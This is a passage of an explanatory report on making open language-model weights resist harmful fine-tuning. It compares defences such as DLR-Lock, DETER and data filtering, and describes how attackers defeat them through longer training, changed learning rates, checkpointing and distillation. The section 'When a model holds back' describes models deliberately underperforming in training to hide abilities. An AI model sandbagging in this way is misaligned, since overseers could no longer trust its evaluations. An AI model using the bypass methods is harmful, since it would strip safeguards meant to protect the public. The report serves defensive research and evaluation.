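BECON delayed the damage, but little of its protection was left by 50 epochs. At ten times the learning rate, an attacker needed only five epochs to raise the share of harmful answers to 47.9%. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. This also follows from their theory, since a plateau limits progress per step, but the attacker chooses the size and number of steps.

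BECON did better at preventing a model from relearning biosecurity knowledge. The researchers used a standard method to remove this knowledge from Zephyr-7B, with and without BECON, then fine-tuned the model on examples of that knowledge. After three epochs, accuracy had risen from 26% to 51% without BECON and stayed at 26% with it. With 60 examples, accuracy was 63% without BECON and 36% with it.

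Unlike SpecDef, BECON still allows harmless training. When the researchers fine-tuned the protected Llama-2-7B, its accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews was almost unchanged, at 93.5% instead of 93.9%. Its accuracy rose from 84.1% to 88.5% on sorting news articles and fell from 18.2% to 16.0% on mathematics. The protection reduced some of the model's existing abilities, including a drop of 4.6 points on a test of school science questions. It depends on the harmful examples the developer chose, and may be weaker when an attacker wants something quite different. A developer could therefore use it against known dangers, but not as a general limit on what a model can learn.

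### How these locks compare with lost plasticity

Networks that lose plasticity through spectral collapse also end up with a high condition number, but mainly because most of their useful curvature has disappeared. Prakash and colleagues' formula allows a comparison with SpecDef. It gives the minimum curvature a direction needs for the network to learn in it within the training budget, which was about 0.69 in the earlier example, with 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Spectral collapse lowers most curvatures below this minimum without changing it. SpecDef raises the minimum by inflating a few curvatures, which forces a lower learning rate. At a rate of 0.000001, the minimum is about 6,900, so the network can no longer learn in time in a direction with a curvature of 100.

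A higher learning rate helps when weight growth in a normalised network has made the steps too small, but it causes a model altered by SpecDef to collapse. The closest natural counterpart to SpecDef is the network without normalisation, whose growing weights made its outputs so sensitive that training became unstable.

Rosati and colleagues expect defences that flatten the loss to be even easier to defeat than their own, because an attacker can take larger steps when the loss is flat. This weakens the case for using ordinary loss of plasticity as a barrier. It applies only partly to spectral collapse, because a collapsed network still has a few steep directions that limit how far an attacker can raise the learning rate.

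Ordinary loss of plasticity may have the advantage of being harder to undo completely. SpecDef preserves everything the original network computed, so reversing it recovers the full model. Long training can change the features themselves and discard detail that a later task needs, which rescaling the weights cannot restore. But the losses that researchers have measured in language models are far weaker than SpecDef's effect. After nearly two trillion tokens of training on changing languages, models learned Vietnamese only slightly less well, whereas SpecDef made standard fine-tuning fail within about ten steps.

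## Can architecture or pretraining make later learning costly?

A developer can make fine-tuning take more compute by rebuilding parts of a finished model or by changing how it is pretrained. These methods don't rely on a few inflated weights, so the quick repairs that defeat curvature-based locks don't work on them. But the measured increases in compute are fairly small and depend heavily on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

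### Why searching for resistant weights tends to fail

Sakamoto and colleagues, at Apple, propose an architectural lock called DLR-Lock (the letters stand for "deep low-rank"). They chose it after considering simpler ways to alter the weights. One is to insert a matrix $A$ and its inverse between two consecutive linear layers, $W_1$ and $W_2$:

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)$$

The outputs stay the same, and some choices of $A$ make both new layers very hard to train. But the product of the two layers doesn't depend on $A$, so an informed attacker can get back to a form that trains well with negligible effort.

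To rule out such a simple repair, the developer might use training to find weights that resist further training. Sakamoto and colleagues call this a self-made trap, because gradient descent would have to find the weights at which it fails. The attacker also has the published weights and can compute the same gradients as the developer. The main evidence is that a search on the small digit-recognition network never found sharply curved weights that kept its original outputs. The researchers repeated the search while rewarding sharpness in only the first layer, a random tenth of the weights, or a random half, and it failed each time.

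This argument is not a proof. TAR and BECON both use training to find resistant weights and delay an attacker somewhat, though the trap may help explain why they don't delay an attacker more. The digit experiments also measured sharpness and distance from the original weights, not the difficulty of fine-tuning.

Another option is to insert a learned module that makes gradients vanish or explode. Sakamoto and colleagues expect that it would be hard to preserve the model's performance with a module strong enough to do this and hidden too well to remove.

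### Cheap to run, expensive to train

DLR-Lock relies on the fact that training a network takes more memory than running it, which doesn't depend on finding special weights. To run a network, a computer calculates each layer's activities from those of the previous layer, which it can then discard. During training it has to store every layer's activities, because a weight's gradient depends on both the activity of the sending unit and an error that is calculated later, working backward from the output. A deeper network therefore needs more memory to train but not to run.

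Each block of a language model contains attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. DLR-Lock replaces the feed-forward part with a long chain of thin layers:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha_i\, U_i\, \sigma\big(V_i\, \mathrm{norm}(h_i)\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of $d$ numbers that represents a token. After normalisation, $V_i$ reduces it to $r$ numbers, $\sigma$ is the activation function, $U_i$ expands the result back to $d$ numbers, and $\alpha_i$ is a learned scale. In Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, $d$ is 1,024 and the researchers set $r$ to 32. Each thin layer then has about 66,000 weights, so 141 of them fit into the 9.4 million weights of the original part. The model has 28 blocks, so a signal now passes through 3,948 thin layers.

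During training, each thin layer requires storing about $3d$, or 3,072, extra numbers per token, which is about 433,000 per token for a whole chain. Freezing the chains and training only the rest of the model reduces this to about a third, which must still be stored because the gradient of the normalisation step depends on that step's input. Under the simplest kind of fine-tuning, the processor time needed provably grows at least in proportion to $d/r$, which is 32 here.

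However, that proof assumes that the attacker keeps everything in memory. A standard technique, gradient checkpointing, discards most of the activities and recalculates them as needed. This increases the arithmetic by a third, from about 6 operations per weight and token to 8. With checkpointing, the locked model needed 31.8 gigabytes to train, less than the 37.6 that the unlocked model used without it. The memory barrier alone is therefore a small obstacle to an attacker.

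To build the lock, the developer first trains each chain to reproduce the feed-forward part it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's output probabilities. Skipping the first stage gave worse results at every computing budget, so Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that a developer has to pretrain an ordinary model and then lock it.

### How much DLR-Lock slows fine-tuning

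When the researchers fine-tuned the locked Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia articles, it learned more slowly than the original and levelled off at a higher loss. It needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach a loss that both models reached. Recomputation also adds a third to the compute per token, so the locked model needed at least 6.4 times as much compute. This estimate counts only arithmetic that better software can't remove.

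The gap in processor time was 109-fold. Sakamoto and colleagues say this overstates the gap an attacker would face, because their unoptimised software also ran the locked model's forward pass slowly, and an attacker could speed that up. A training step on the locked model took 24.1 times as long as on the original, but only 5.26 times as long after standard software had compiled both models. Multiplying 5.26 by the 4.8-fold difference in tokens gives a rough estimate of about 25-fold for the gap after compilation.

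Qwen3-1.7B resisted more strongly, with 10 times as many tokens and a floor of 13.3. But the increase with size did not appear in models that the researchers pretrained themselves and then fine-tuned on several kinds of data. The table shows how many times as much training the locked versions needed to reach the same result, counted in tokens for the first five rows and in steps for the last:

| Fine-tuning data | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
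|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Following instructions | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Harmful answers | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Computer code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The locking factor has to hold for every task, so the weakest result matters most. On film reviews, fine-tuning was slower only because each step took longer. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model already separates positive reviews from negative ones internally, so fine-tuning hardly has to change the feed-forward parts. The same may be true of some harmful uses, if the model already has the knowledge and the attacker only needs to get the model to use it.

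Sakamoto and colleagues locked their 1.7-billion-parameter model with chains of 1 to 142 layers, keeping the number of weights the same. All the versions learned about equally slowly per token, so depth does not explain the extra tokens. The researchers attribute the slow learning to the mismatch between the new layers and the parts they replaced. They did not test a version whose replacement had the original shape, so the cause could also be the distillation itself. Depth does increase the memory and time that each step takes.

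### What the lock costs its owner, and what it costs to remove

Locking lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 40.3% to 36.8%. Larger models lost more, falling from 55.4% to 48.5% at 1.7 billion parameters and from 73.0% to 58.1% at 8 billion. The researchers plausibly attribute the losses to a distillation budget that did not grow with the model and to text that differed from Qwen's own pretraining data. Locking did little harm to the models they had pretrained on the same text, but those models scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing, so the test could not have shown a loss. The 15-point drop in the 8-billion-parameter model is still far larger than the definition of a lock allows.

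The lock also slows the model for people who only run it. The thin layers have to run one after another, and the slowdown is greatest when there is little text to process at once. With specialised software, the locked Qwen3-8B took 1.22 times as long as the original to read a text of about 32,000 tokens. It took 2.35 times as long when the same number of tokens came in pieces of 1,024, and 5.91 times as long for a single request of 128 tokens. Using chains of 35 layers instead of 143 reduced the slowdown on the 32,000-token text from 1.22 to 1.04 times, but it also reduces the compute an attacker needs for each training step.

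An attacker can also distil the chains back into ordinary feed-forward parts. For Qwen3-0.6B, this took about $7.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, slightly more than the $6.3 \times 10^{18}$ used to create the lock. That is as much compute as 50 of the fine-tuning runs on Wikipedia articles, or a fifth of an efficient pretraining run for a model of this size. Sakamoto and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound because the recovered model was still improving. An attacker may also not have the text used for the lock, and recovery was less efficient with other web text.

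Suppose one fine-tuning run takes 1 unit of compute and recovering the model takes about 50. Recovery followed by fine-tuning then takes about 51 units, so the locking factor for that job can't be much above 51. A job ten times as long would take 60 units instead of 10, which limits the factor to 6. If 100 people share one recovered model, each person's share of the compute for a single run is about 1.5 units. These limits assume that the recovered model is good enough for the job. A processor that performs 400 trillion operations per second would finish the recovery in about five hours. A larger model would take much longer to recover, but its developer would also need longer to lock it.

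### Pretraining with a private mask

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretraining method that makes a model resist fine-tuning. A short warm-up identifies the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. Pretraining then changes only these weights, while the other 30% keep their initial random values but still take part in every calculation. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps secret the mask, which is the list of trained weights. Anyone who fine-tunes the model without the mask will also change the untrained weights, which the researchers expect to disrupt what the model has learned.

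Trusted users who have the mask can fine-tune only the trained weights, which gave better results in the researchers' tests than fine-tuning without the mask. A developer could also use it to correct faults while still hindering fine-tuning by everyone else, but if the mask leaked, anyone could use it to fine-tune any published copy.

The theory behind the method is weak. Wang and colleagues argue that the pretraining loss rises when fine-tuning moves the untrained weights, because the loss curves upwards in those directions. But pretraining never minimised the loss along those directions, so it usually has a slope there too. Suppose the slope along one untrained weight is 1 and the curvature is 10. Moving the weight downhill by 0.01 changes the loss by

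$$-1 \times 0.01 + \tfrac12 \times 10 \times 0.01^2 = -0.0095$$

so the loss falls. Even if it rose, that would be forgetting, which doesn't prevent an attacker from teaching the model something new.

In the experiments, fine-tuning without the mask did work less well. The table gives accuracy for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, TinyLlama, with ordinary and masked pretraining:

| Task | Guessing | Ordinary, before fine-tuning | Masked, before | Ordinary, after | Masked, after |
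|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 50% | 50.7% | 50.8% | 83.1% | 76.0% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 50% | 50.6% | 50.7% | 79.4% | 63.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 33% | 36.8% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 59.5% |

The masked model still learned a good deal. Sakamoto and colleagues also object that both versions scored close to chance before fine-tuning, so they had little ability to lose and these scores can't show that masking preserves a model's abilities. Pretraining used 20,000 updates, each on 32 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 164 million tokens in total. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 22 billion tokens for a model of this size.

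The short pretraining also makes the results after fine-tuning hard to interpret. The masked model had fewer weights to train, so it may have learned less that was useful for the later tasks. Distinguishing this from real resistance would require a test on a competent model. The secrecy of the mask also needs a harder test. Wang and colleagues considered only an attacker who looks at gradient sizes without knowing what pattern to expect, and Sakamoto and colleagues think other statistics of the weights might reveal the mask.

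### Withholding knowledge

DLR-Lock and the private mask make everything harder to learn, including harmless things, while data filtering targets a single subject by removing text about it before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of them filtered out text related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. In a weaker version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

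The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a finished model's internal response to a harmful subject.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power. Their fine-tuning text came from a project that cost more than $200,000 and also produced other datasets and test questions, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

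Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. These figures measure how little the models knew about medicine after pretraining, not how hard it would be to teach them medicine later.

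A filtered model can learn as fast as an unfiltered one and still need more training, because it starts at a higher loss. Suppose two models both lower their loss on a subject by 0.1 for every million tokens, and an attacker wants a loss of 2.0. An unfiltered model that starts at 2.1 needs 1 million tokens, while a filtered one that starts at 2.6 needs 6 million. The locking factor would be 6, although neither model has lost any plasticity.

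Experiments support this distinction. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so they could still learn new behaviour on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could also use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. No defence in that study withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts.

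O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. If so, filtering would do little for CodeBot, the imagined coding assistant, because its users supply knowledge about software vulnerabilities themselves and its growing reluctance to refuse is a general tendency.

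### Training against a subject

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about biology late in pretraining. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the documents often raised the models' scores on the tests of biological knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler method. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining text and then used some of the removed documents to train the model in the opposite direction. After every 50 ordinary steps, the method takes one step that raises the loss on medical text. In its simplest form, this step is

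$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{med}}(\theta)$$

The plus sign reverses gradient descent. The factor $c$, which sets the strength, was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation. Ordinary pretraining continues between them and helps preserve the model's other abilities.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an ordinary, unfiltered model. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions:

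| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | DETER | DETER compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

A worse starting point can't fully explain these differences. Before fine-tuning, the largest model with RMU did worse on medical questions than the one with DETER, yet it needed only 0.15 million tokens of fine-tuning. DETER normally keeps separate optimiser states for its ordinary and reversed steps. When a 113-million-parameter model used one state for both, its loss on medical papers before fine-tuning was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 for the version with separate states. Nearly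 all of the extra loss disappeared within a few fine-tuning steps, and the model needed no more fine-tuning than the other version.

DETER therefore combines missing knowledge with slower learning, and the slower learning is close to a loss of plasticity in one subject. Glarou and Jaggi leave open why learning slows. Their fine-tuning tests used only medical text, so they don't show whether the models would learn other subjects more slowly too. Both DETER and filtering alone did some damage to neighbouring knowledge. In the largest model, DETER raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59 compared with the unfiltered model, and filtering alone raised it by 0.44. The loss on general text rose by only 0.01.

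The effect grows with model size over the range tested. This is encouraging for a developer, because large language models seem to lose plasticity in the ordinary way only after enormous amounts of training. But the largest model had about 1 billion parameters, the researchers pretrained only one model for each condition, and the results for medicine may not hold for more dangerous subjects.

In absolute terms, undoing DETER took very little compute. Every model reached the target, and 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. At 6 operations per weight per token, training on them takes about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or half a minute on the processor that would need five hours to recover Qwen3-0.6B. The ratio of 20 also uses a filtered model as its baseline. An unfiltered model already meets the target without fine-tuning, so the locking factor has no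 finite value here.

In this study, 0.1 million tokens were enough to undo filtering, while in the other, substantial resistance remained after 300 million. The tests probably account for much of the difference. This study measured loss on medical papers, which can fall as soon as a model picks up their style and vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their two largest models on medical questions. At the end of a longer attack, the models with DETER still scored lower than those with document filtering, but those with token filtering resisted about as well as those with DETER.

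DETER increases the number of tokens needed for fine-tuning, and DLR-Lock increases the compute per step, so a developer might want to use both. If the effects were independent, 20 times as many tokens at 5 times the compute per step would require 100 times as much compute in total. But DLR-Lock replaces the feed-forward weights with new ones trained only to reproduce the old outputs, and the resulting network may not be as hard to fine-tune as the original. Locking the model might therefore remove some of the resistance that DETER added.

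## How could anyone tell that a ceiling holds?

A locking factor describes a slowdown, in which the model can still learn the task but needs several times as much compute. A cap would be a level of performance that no practical amount of training could exceed. A capability ceiling ought to be a cap, but the known methods produce at best a slowdown against an informed attacker, and the two can look the same in an experiment.

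Suppose two models train on the same new task, and their losses after $t$ steps are

$$L_{\text{slow}} = 1 + 2e^{-t/10{,}000} \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_{\text{capped}} = 2.5 + 0.5e^{-t/2{,}090}$$

The slow model and the capped one both start at 3.0 and reach 2.81 after 1,000 steps, so a tester who stops there can't tell them apart. After 2,000 steps they are at 2.64 and 2.69, a difference that random variation between runs could easily hide. The gap becomes obvious only much later. At 10,000 steps, the slow model has reached 1.74, while the capped one has levelled off at 2.50.

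Even the capped model's curve describes only one training recipe, and a different learning rate might remove the floor at 2.5. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the resources needed for the adaptation, but no number of failed runs gives a lower limit unless someone can also show that the untried recipes would fail.

### How long a slowdown lasts

Sakamoto and colleagues estimated that DLR-Lock raised the compute needed for adaptation on Wikipedia articles by a factor of at least 6.4. At a factor of 6.4, an adaptation that costs $1,000 on the original model costs $6,400 on the locked one. That cost halves each time the price of compute halves, so it returns to $1,000 after about 2.7 halvings ($\log_2 6.4$).

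Epoch AI estimates how fast this happens from sales of AI chips. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the performance that an average dollar bought grew by about 49% a year after inflation, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. At that rate, a factor of 6.4 lasts about 4.6 years. The 90% interval for the growth rate, 36% to 66%, gives a range of 3.7 to 6 years. In general, if $T$ is the doubling time, a factor of $\kappa$ lasts

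$$T \log_2 \kappa$$

so a factor of 100 lasts about 11 years and a factor of 1,000 about 17. Each tenfold increase in the factor adds less than six years.

After 4.6 years, the unlocked model would cost only about $156 to adapt, and the locked one would still cost 6.4 times as much, or about $1,000. Someone with $1,000 to spend, whom the lock once kept out, could then afford to adapt it, so for a given budget the lock only postpones the adaptation.

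The length of the delay is uncertain. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, and at that rate the factor of 6.4 would last 32 years. Growth then sped up to roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips, which would shorten the delay to 2.7 years. Epoch AI also uses purchase prices, but most attackers would rent, and rents can rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers competing to pay $14 an hour for a single chip, and KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that Nebius announced its second increase in three months, effective October 1, 2026. By late November, rents were falling again, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A lock might therefore get slightly stronger in some years, but a developer can't count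 on that.

### Predicting how well a model will learn

It would be better to know before release how well a model can learn, without having to train it. Wang and colleagues, who constructed the network with nearly full feature rank that could not learn its new task, propose a measure for this purpose called optimisation readiness. They want to predict the share of the loss that $k$ steps of training would remove:

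$$\mathcal{G}^{(k)} = \frac{L(\theta) - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_k)]}{L(\theta)}$$

If the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the gain is 0.2. Readiness is the product of two quantities that anyone with the weights and some data for the task can estimate:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{L} \times \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + V}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient over the whole task, and $V$ measures how much the gradients of small batches vary around it. The left-hand fraction, gradient strength, is large if the gradient is large compared with the remaining loss. The right-hand fraction, gradient reliability, is close to 1 if the batch gradients are similar and close to 0 if they are mostly noise. With a loss of 0.5, $\lVert g \rVert^2 = 0.04$ and $V = 0.12$, strength is 0.08, reliability is 0.25 and readiness is 0.02.

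Wang and colleagues prove that readiness guarantees some progress. They assume that batch gradients are correct on average and that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the weights move. If $R$ is the reliability and $\alpha = \eta\beta/R$ lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\mathcal{G}^{(1)} \ge \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\beta}\,\mathrm{OR}$$

In the example, with $\beta = 2$ and a learning rate of 0.0625, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and one step removes at least 0.25% of the loss on average.

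They tested the measure on small networks that were losing plasticity. One had two hidden layers of five units and learned a slowly changing prediction problem. The other had three hidden layers of 100 units and classified digits with scrambled pixels. They saved copies throughout training and asked how often each measure correctly identified which of two copies would learn a new task better:

| Measure | Prediction problem, 1 step | Prediction problem, 100 steps | Scrambled digits, 1 step | Scrambled digits, 100 steps |
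|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98.7% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of features | 69.8% | 70.4% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Rank of the Hessian | 73.4% | 74.6% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 67.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |

On the digits, counting active units ranked copies correctly less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Readiness did best throughout, but on the digits its lead over effective rank shrank from 4.8 points to 2.6 as the horizon grew. Fine-tuning attacks can last thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues leave larger networks to future work. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how much extra training the worse copy would need.

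### Could a measurement certify a ceiling?

The theorem about readiness can't certify a ceiling, because it gives a minimum for how much a model will learn, and a ceiling requires a maximum. A high score shows that the model can learn, but a low score leaves open whether it can. The small network of clones, whose eight weights were all 0.5, has a readiness of exactly zero because its gradients cancel, yet changing two of those weights let it learn. The measure could also mislead in the other direction, since a model altered by SpecDef would probably score highly because its inflated weights produce large gradients, even though ordinary fine-tuning ruins it.

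The developer also has to calculate readiness for a particular task, which requires examples of whatever the attacker will teach. Measures that ignore the task don't need these examples, but Wang and colleagues' counterexamples show that they can give favourable results even when the network can't make any progress in training. In language models, the usual internal signs didn't reliably track the loss of plasticity either.

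*Local Redundancy* (2026) comes closer to what a certificate would need. It uses compression theory to measure how wide a range of probability distributions a network can reach from its present weights. A small range indicates a rigid network. The paper reports that this measure predicts performance on future tasks better than existing measures, which correlate poorly with that performance. But it covers only a neighbourhood of the current weights, which an attacker can leave by training for longer, adding noise or editing the weights.

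This problem probably affects any certificate for a published model. An attacker can change the weights file into any other set of weights of the same size, so no property of the current weights limits the result. A certificate would have to set a minimum on the effort needed to get there by any route. The existing proofs cover much narrower cases, such as gradient descent without noise, or fine-tuning that keeps every activity in memory.

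A certificate is more plausible for a fine-tuning service, where the company fixes the optimiser, the learning rate and the maximum number of steps. Testers could then use the same settings as customers and would need to vary only the data.

### How small changes overturn a test

For published weights, the alternative to a certificate is to test the model by attacking it. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined RepNoise and TAR, two defences that had seemed to resist fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the original conclusions no longer held after changes to the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the fine-tuning data. The seed is the most worrying of these because it controls things like the order of the examples, so an attacker could change it by accident and defeat the defence.

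Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defences to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 9,000 harmful questions and answers. Each run made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps, at one of three learning rates. At 21 points in each run, the researchers rated the usefulness of the model's answers to other harmful requests from 0 to 1 and tested its general ability.

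In all 72 runs on defended models, the final score was higher than at release, by 0.372 on average. Counting any increase as a failure of the defence is a lenient standard, since the smallest was only 0.022. The final scores of undefended models provide stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most runs, the harmful answers returned during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defences caused little delay.

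One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr-7B, which never scored above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the protected model answered only 42.5% of the general questions correctly at release, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary one. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that the attack ran for only three passes, so a longer one might have succeeded.

Their explanation is that each defence is designed against a limited attacker. Some protect the model against small changes to its weights and others against a short simulated attack, but nothing maintains the protection once training changes the model further. The same reasoning applies when a developer checks for loss of plasticity with a probe of fixed length.

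### What a fair test has to vary

These results, together with earlier ones, show which parts of a test can change its verdict:

| What the tester varies | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Length of training | Harmful answers increased in all 72 of Zloczower and colleagues' defended runs |
| Learning rate | Three defences that held at 0.000001 failed at 0.000005 |
| Seed, software, schedule, prompt format and data | Such changes overturned the results for RepNoise and TAR |
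| Order of the data | Gradual changes of task kept a network trainable when abrupt ones did not |
| Edits to the weights before training | A little noise freed networks of cloned units |
| Size of the network | Enlarging a model restored normal training after SpecDef |

The test should also cover different kinds of tampering. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of such attacks, includes fine-tuning on openly harmful data, LoRA, and harmless fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident. It also includes harmful examples hidden in a mostly harmless dataset, which can get past a company's checks, and attacks that alter the model's internal representations directly.

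Each attack needs an undefended model, trained in the same way, for comparison. It also needs a measure of general ability, because a tester can otherwise mistake a broken model for a successful attack. During one of Zloczower and colleagues' attacks, Qwen3-8B, defended with VAA, reached a harmfulness of 0.363, but its general score fell from 45.5% to 25.5% by the end, so the attacker had gained little. Llama-2-7B, defended with Vaccine, became more harmful while its general score rose from 45.1% to 53.7%, so that defence clearly failed.

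Claims that a lock permits harmless learning also need testing under varied training settings. To show that models protected by TAR could still learn other subjects, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned them on economics texts, then checked that the protection against dangerous knowledge remained. They used only one learning rate, 0.000002. Attacks with a learning rate of 0.000005 defeated TAR, so the protection may not survive fine-tuning on economics at a higher rate.

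A thorough test is expensive. To confirm that a $1,000 adaptation now costs at least $6,400, a tester has to spend up to $6,400 on each recipe and see it fail. Five learning rates, three batch sizes and three seeds make 45 recipes, or $288,000. If the claimed factor were 1,000, the same test would cost $45 million. Developers who claim very strong locks will therefore have to extrapolate from shorter runs or smaller models, and a slowdown looks most like a cap in short runs. Even 45 failures would not prove that every recipe fails. If one recipe in 16 worked and the tester chose at random, all 45 would still fail about 5% of the time.

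### Cheaper searches

A lock may be strong partly because a working recipe is hard to find. Sakamoto and colleagues count this search towards the attacker's cost. Suppose the $6,400 covers 20 trials at $220 each and a final run at $2,000. Once someone publishes the successful recipe, the next attacker pays only $2,000, and the factor falls from 6.4 to 2.

AI systems are making such searches cheaper. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended machine learning problems, including some on fine-tuning. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on a single processor for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the model's run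 cost about a thirtieth as much as an average expert's.

If the same saving applied to the 20 trials, they would cost about $1,900 instead of $4,400, and the factor would fall from 6.4 to 3.9. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that they chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, so their figures may overstate progress in research generally. Searching for a way past a lock has both features, since the attacker can usually see within minutes whether the loss is falling.

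Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on these problems has doubled about every three months, roughly seven times as fast as chip performance per dollar. Nobody knows how long this will last. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

AI can also make each run faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, people tried to speed up a fine-tuning script. With Claude Fable 5, they achieved in 4.4 hours what took eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Much of the delay that DLR-Lock first appeared to cause came from unoptimised software, which this kind of work improves.

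A developer can test a lock better by using the same systems to attack it before releasing the model. But the weights stay public, so later attackers will have better systems than the developer did. Some models may refuse to help them, as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both did on one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight problems, but an attacker could use an open model with its refusals removed.

### When a model holds back

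A model might also perform badly in training on purpose. Researchers have trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They have also seen ordinary models score lower on a test after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of the ability being tested. These experiments mostly set up the behaviour or gave the model a reason for it, so they show that it is possible but not how common it is in ordinary training.

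Reinforcement learning is the most vulnerable to a model that hides its ability, because it can strengthen only what the model does. If a model avoids every good answer to a problem, all its attempts get the same low score and training has nothing to reward. The score stays flat, as it would in a model that had lost plasticity. A tester might conclude that the ceiling held, although the model had the ability all along and could use it after release.

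Supervised fine-tuning makes it much harder for a model to hold back. The correct answers come from the data, and the gradient pushes the model towards them regardless of what it would have written. If performance rises after a few worked examples, the model was probably holding back or had never tried the right approach. If it can't fit even its training examples at any of several learning rates, it has more likely lost trainability. Testers can also train it to memorise random strings, which requires no skill that a model would have reason to hide. A network that has lost trainability should struggle with those too.

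This comparison requires correct answers to train on. For abilities beyond those of human experts, nobody may be able to write those answers. Testers would then have to rely on reinforcement learning, where holding back is hardest to detect.

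## How could a system improve while its weights stay fixed?

A capability ceiling limits what further training can do to a model's weights. But a system's abilities also depend on the text the model reads, its notes and tools, how long it works on each problem, and which other models it can ask. All of these can change after release without training, so a ceiling on the weights doesn't limit them.

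### Learning from the prompt

A language model can use facts and examples that appear only in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for material that models can't already know. Experts put together 500 sets of documents, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an obscure product, and wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on them. In a check without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%, the best result among ten models.

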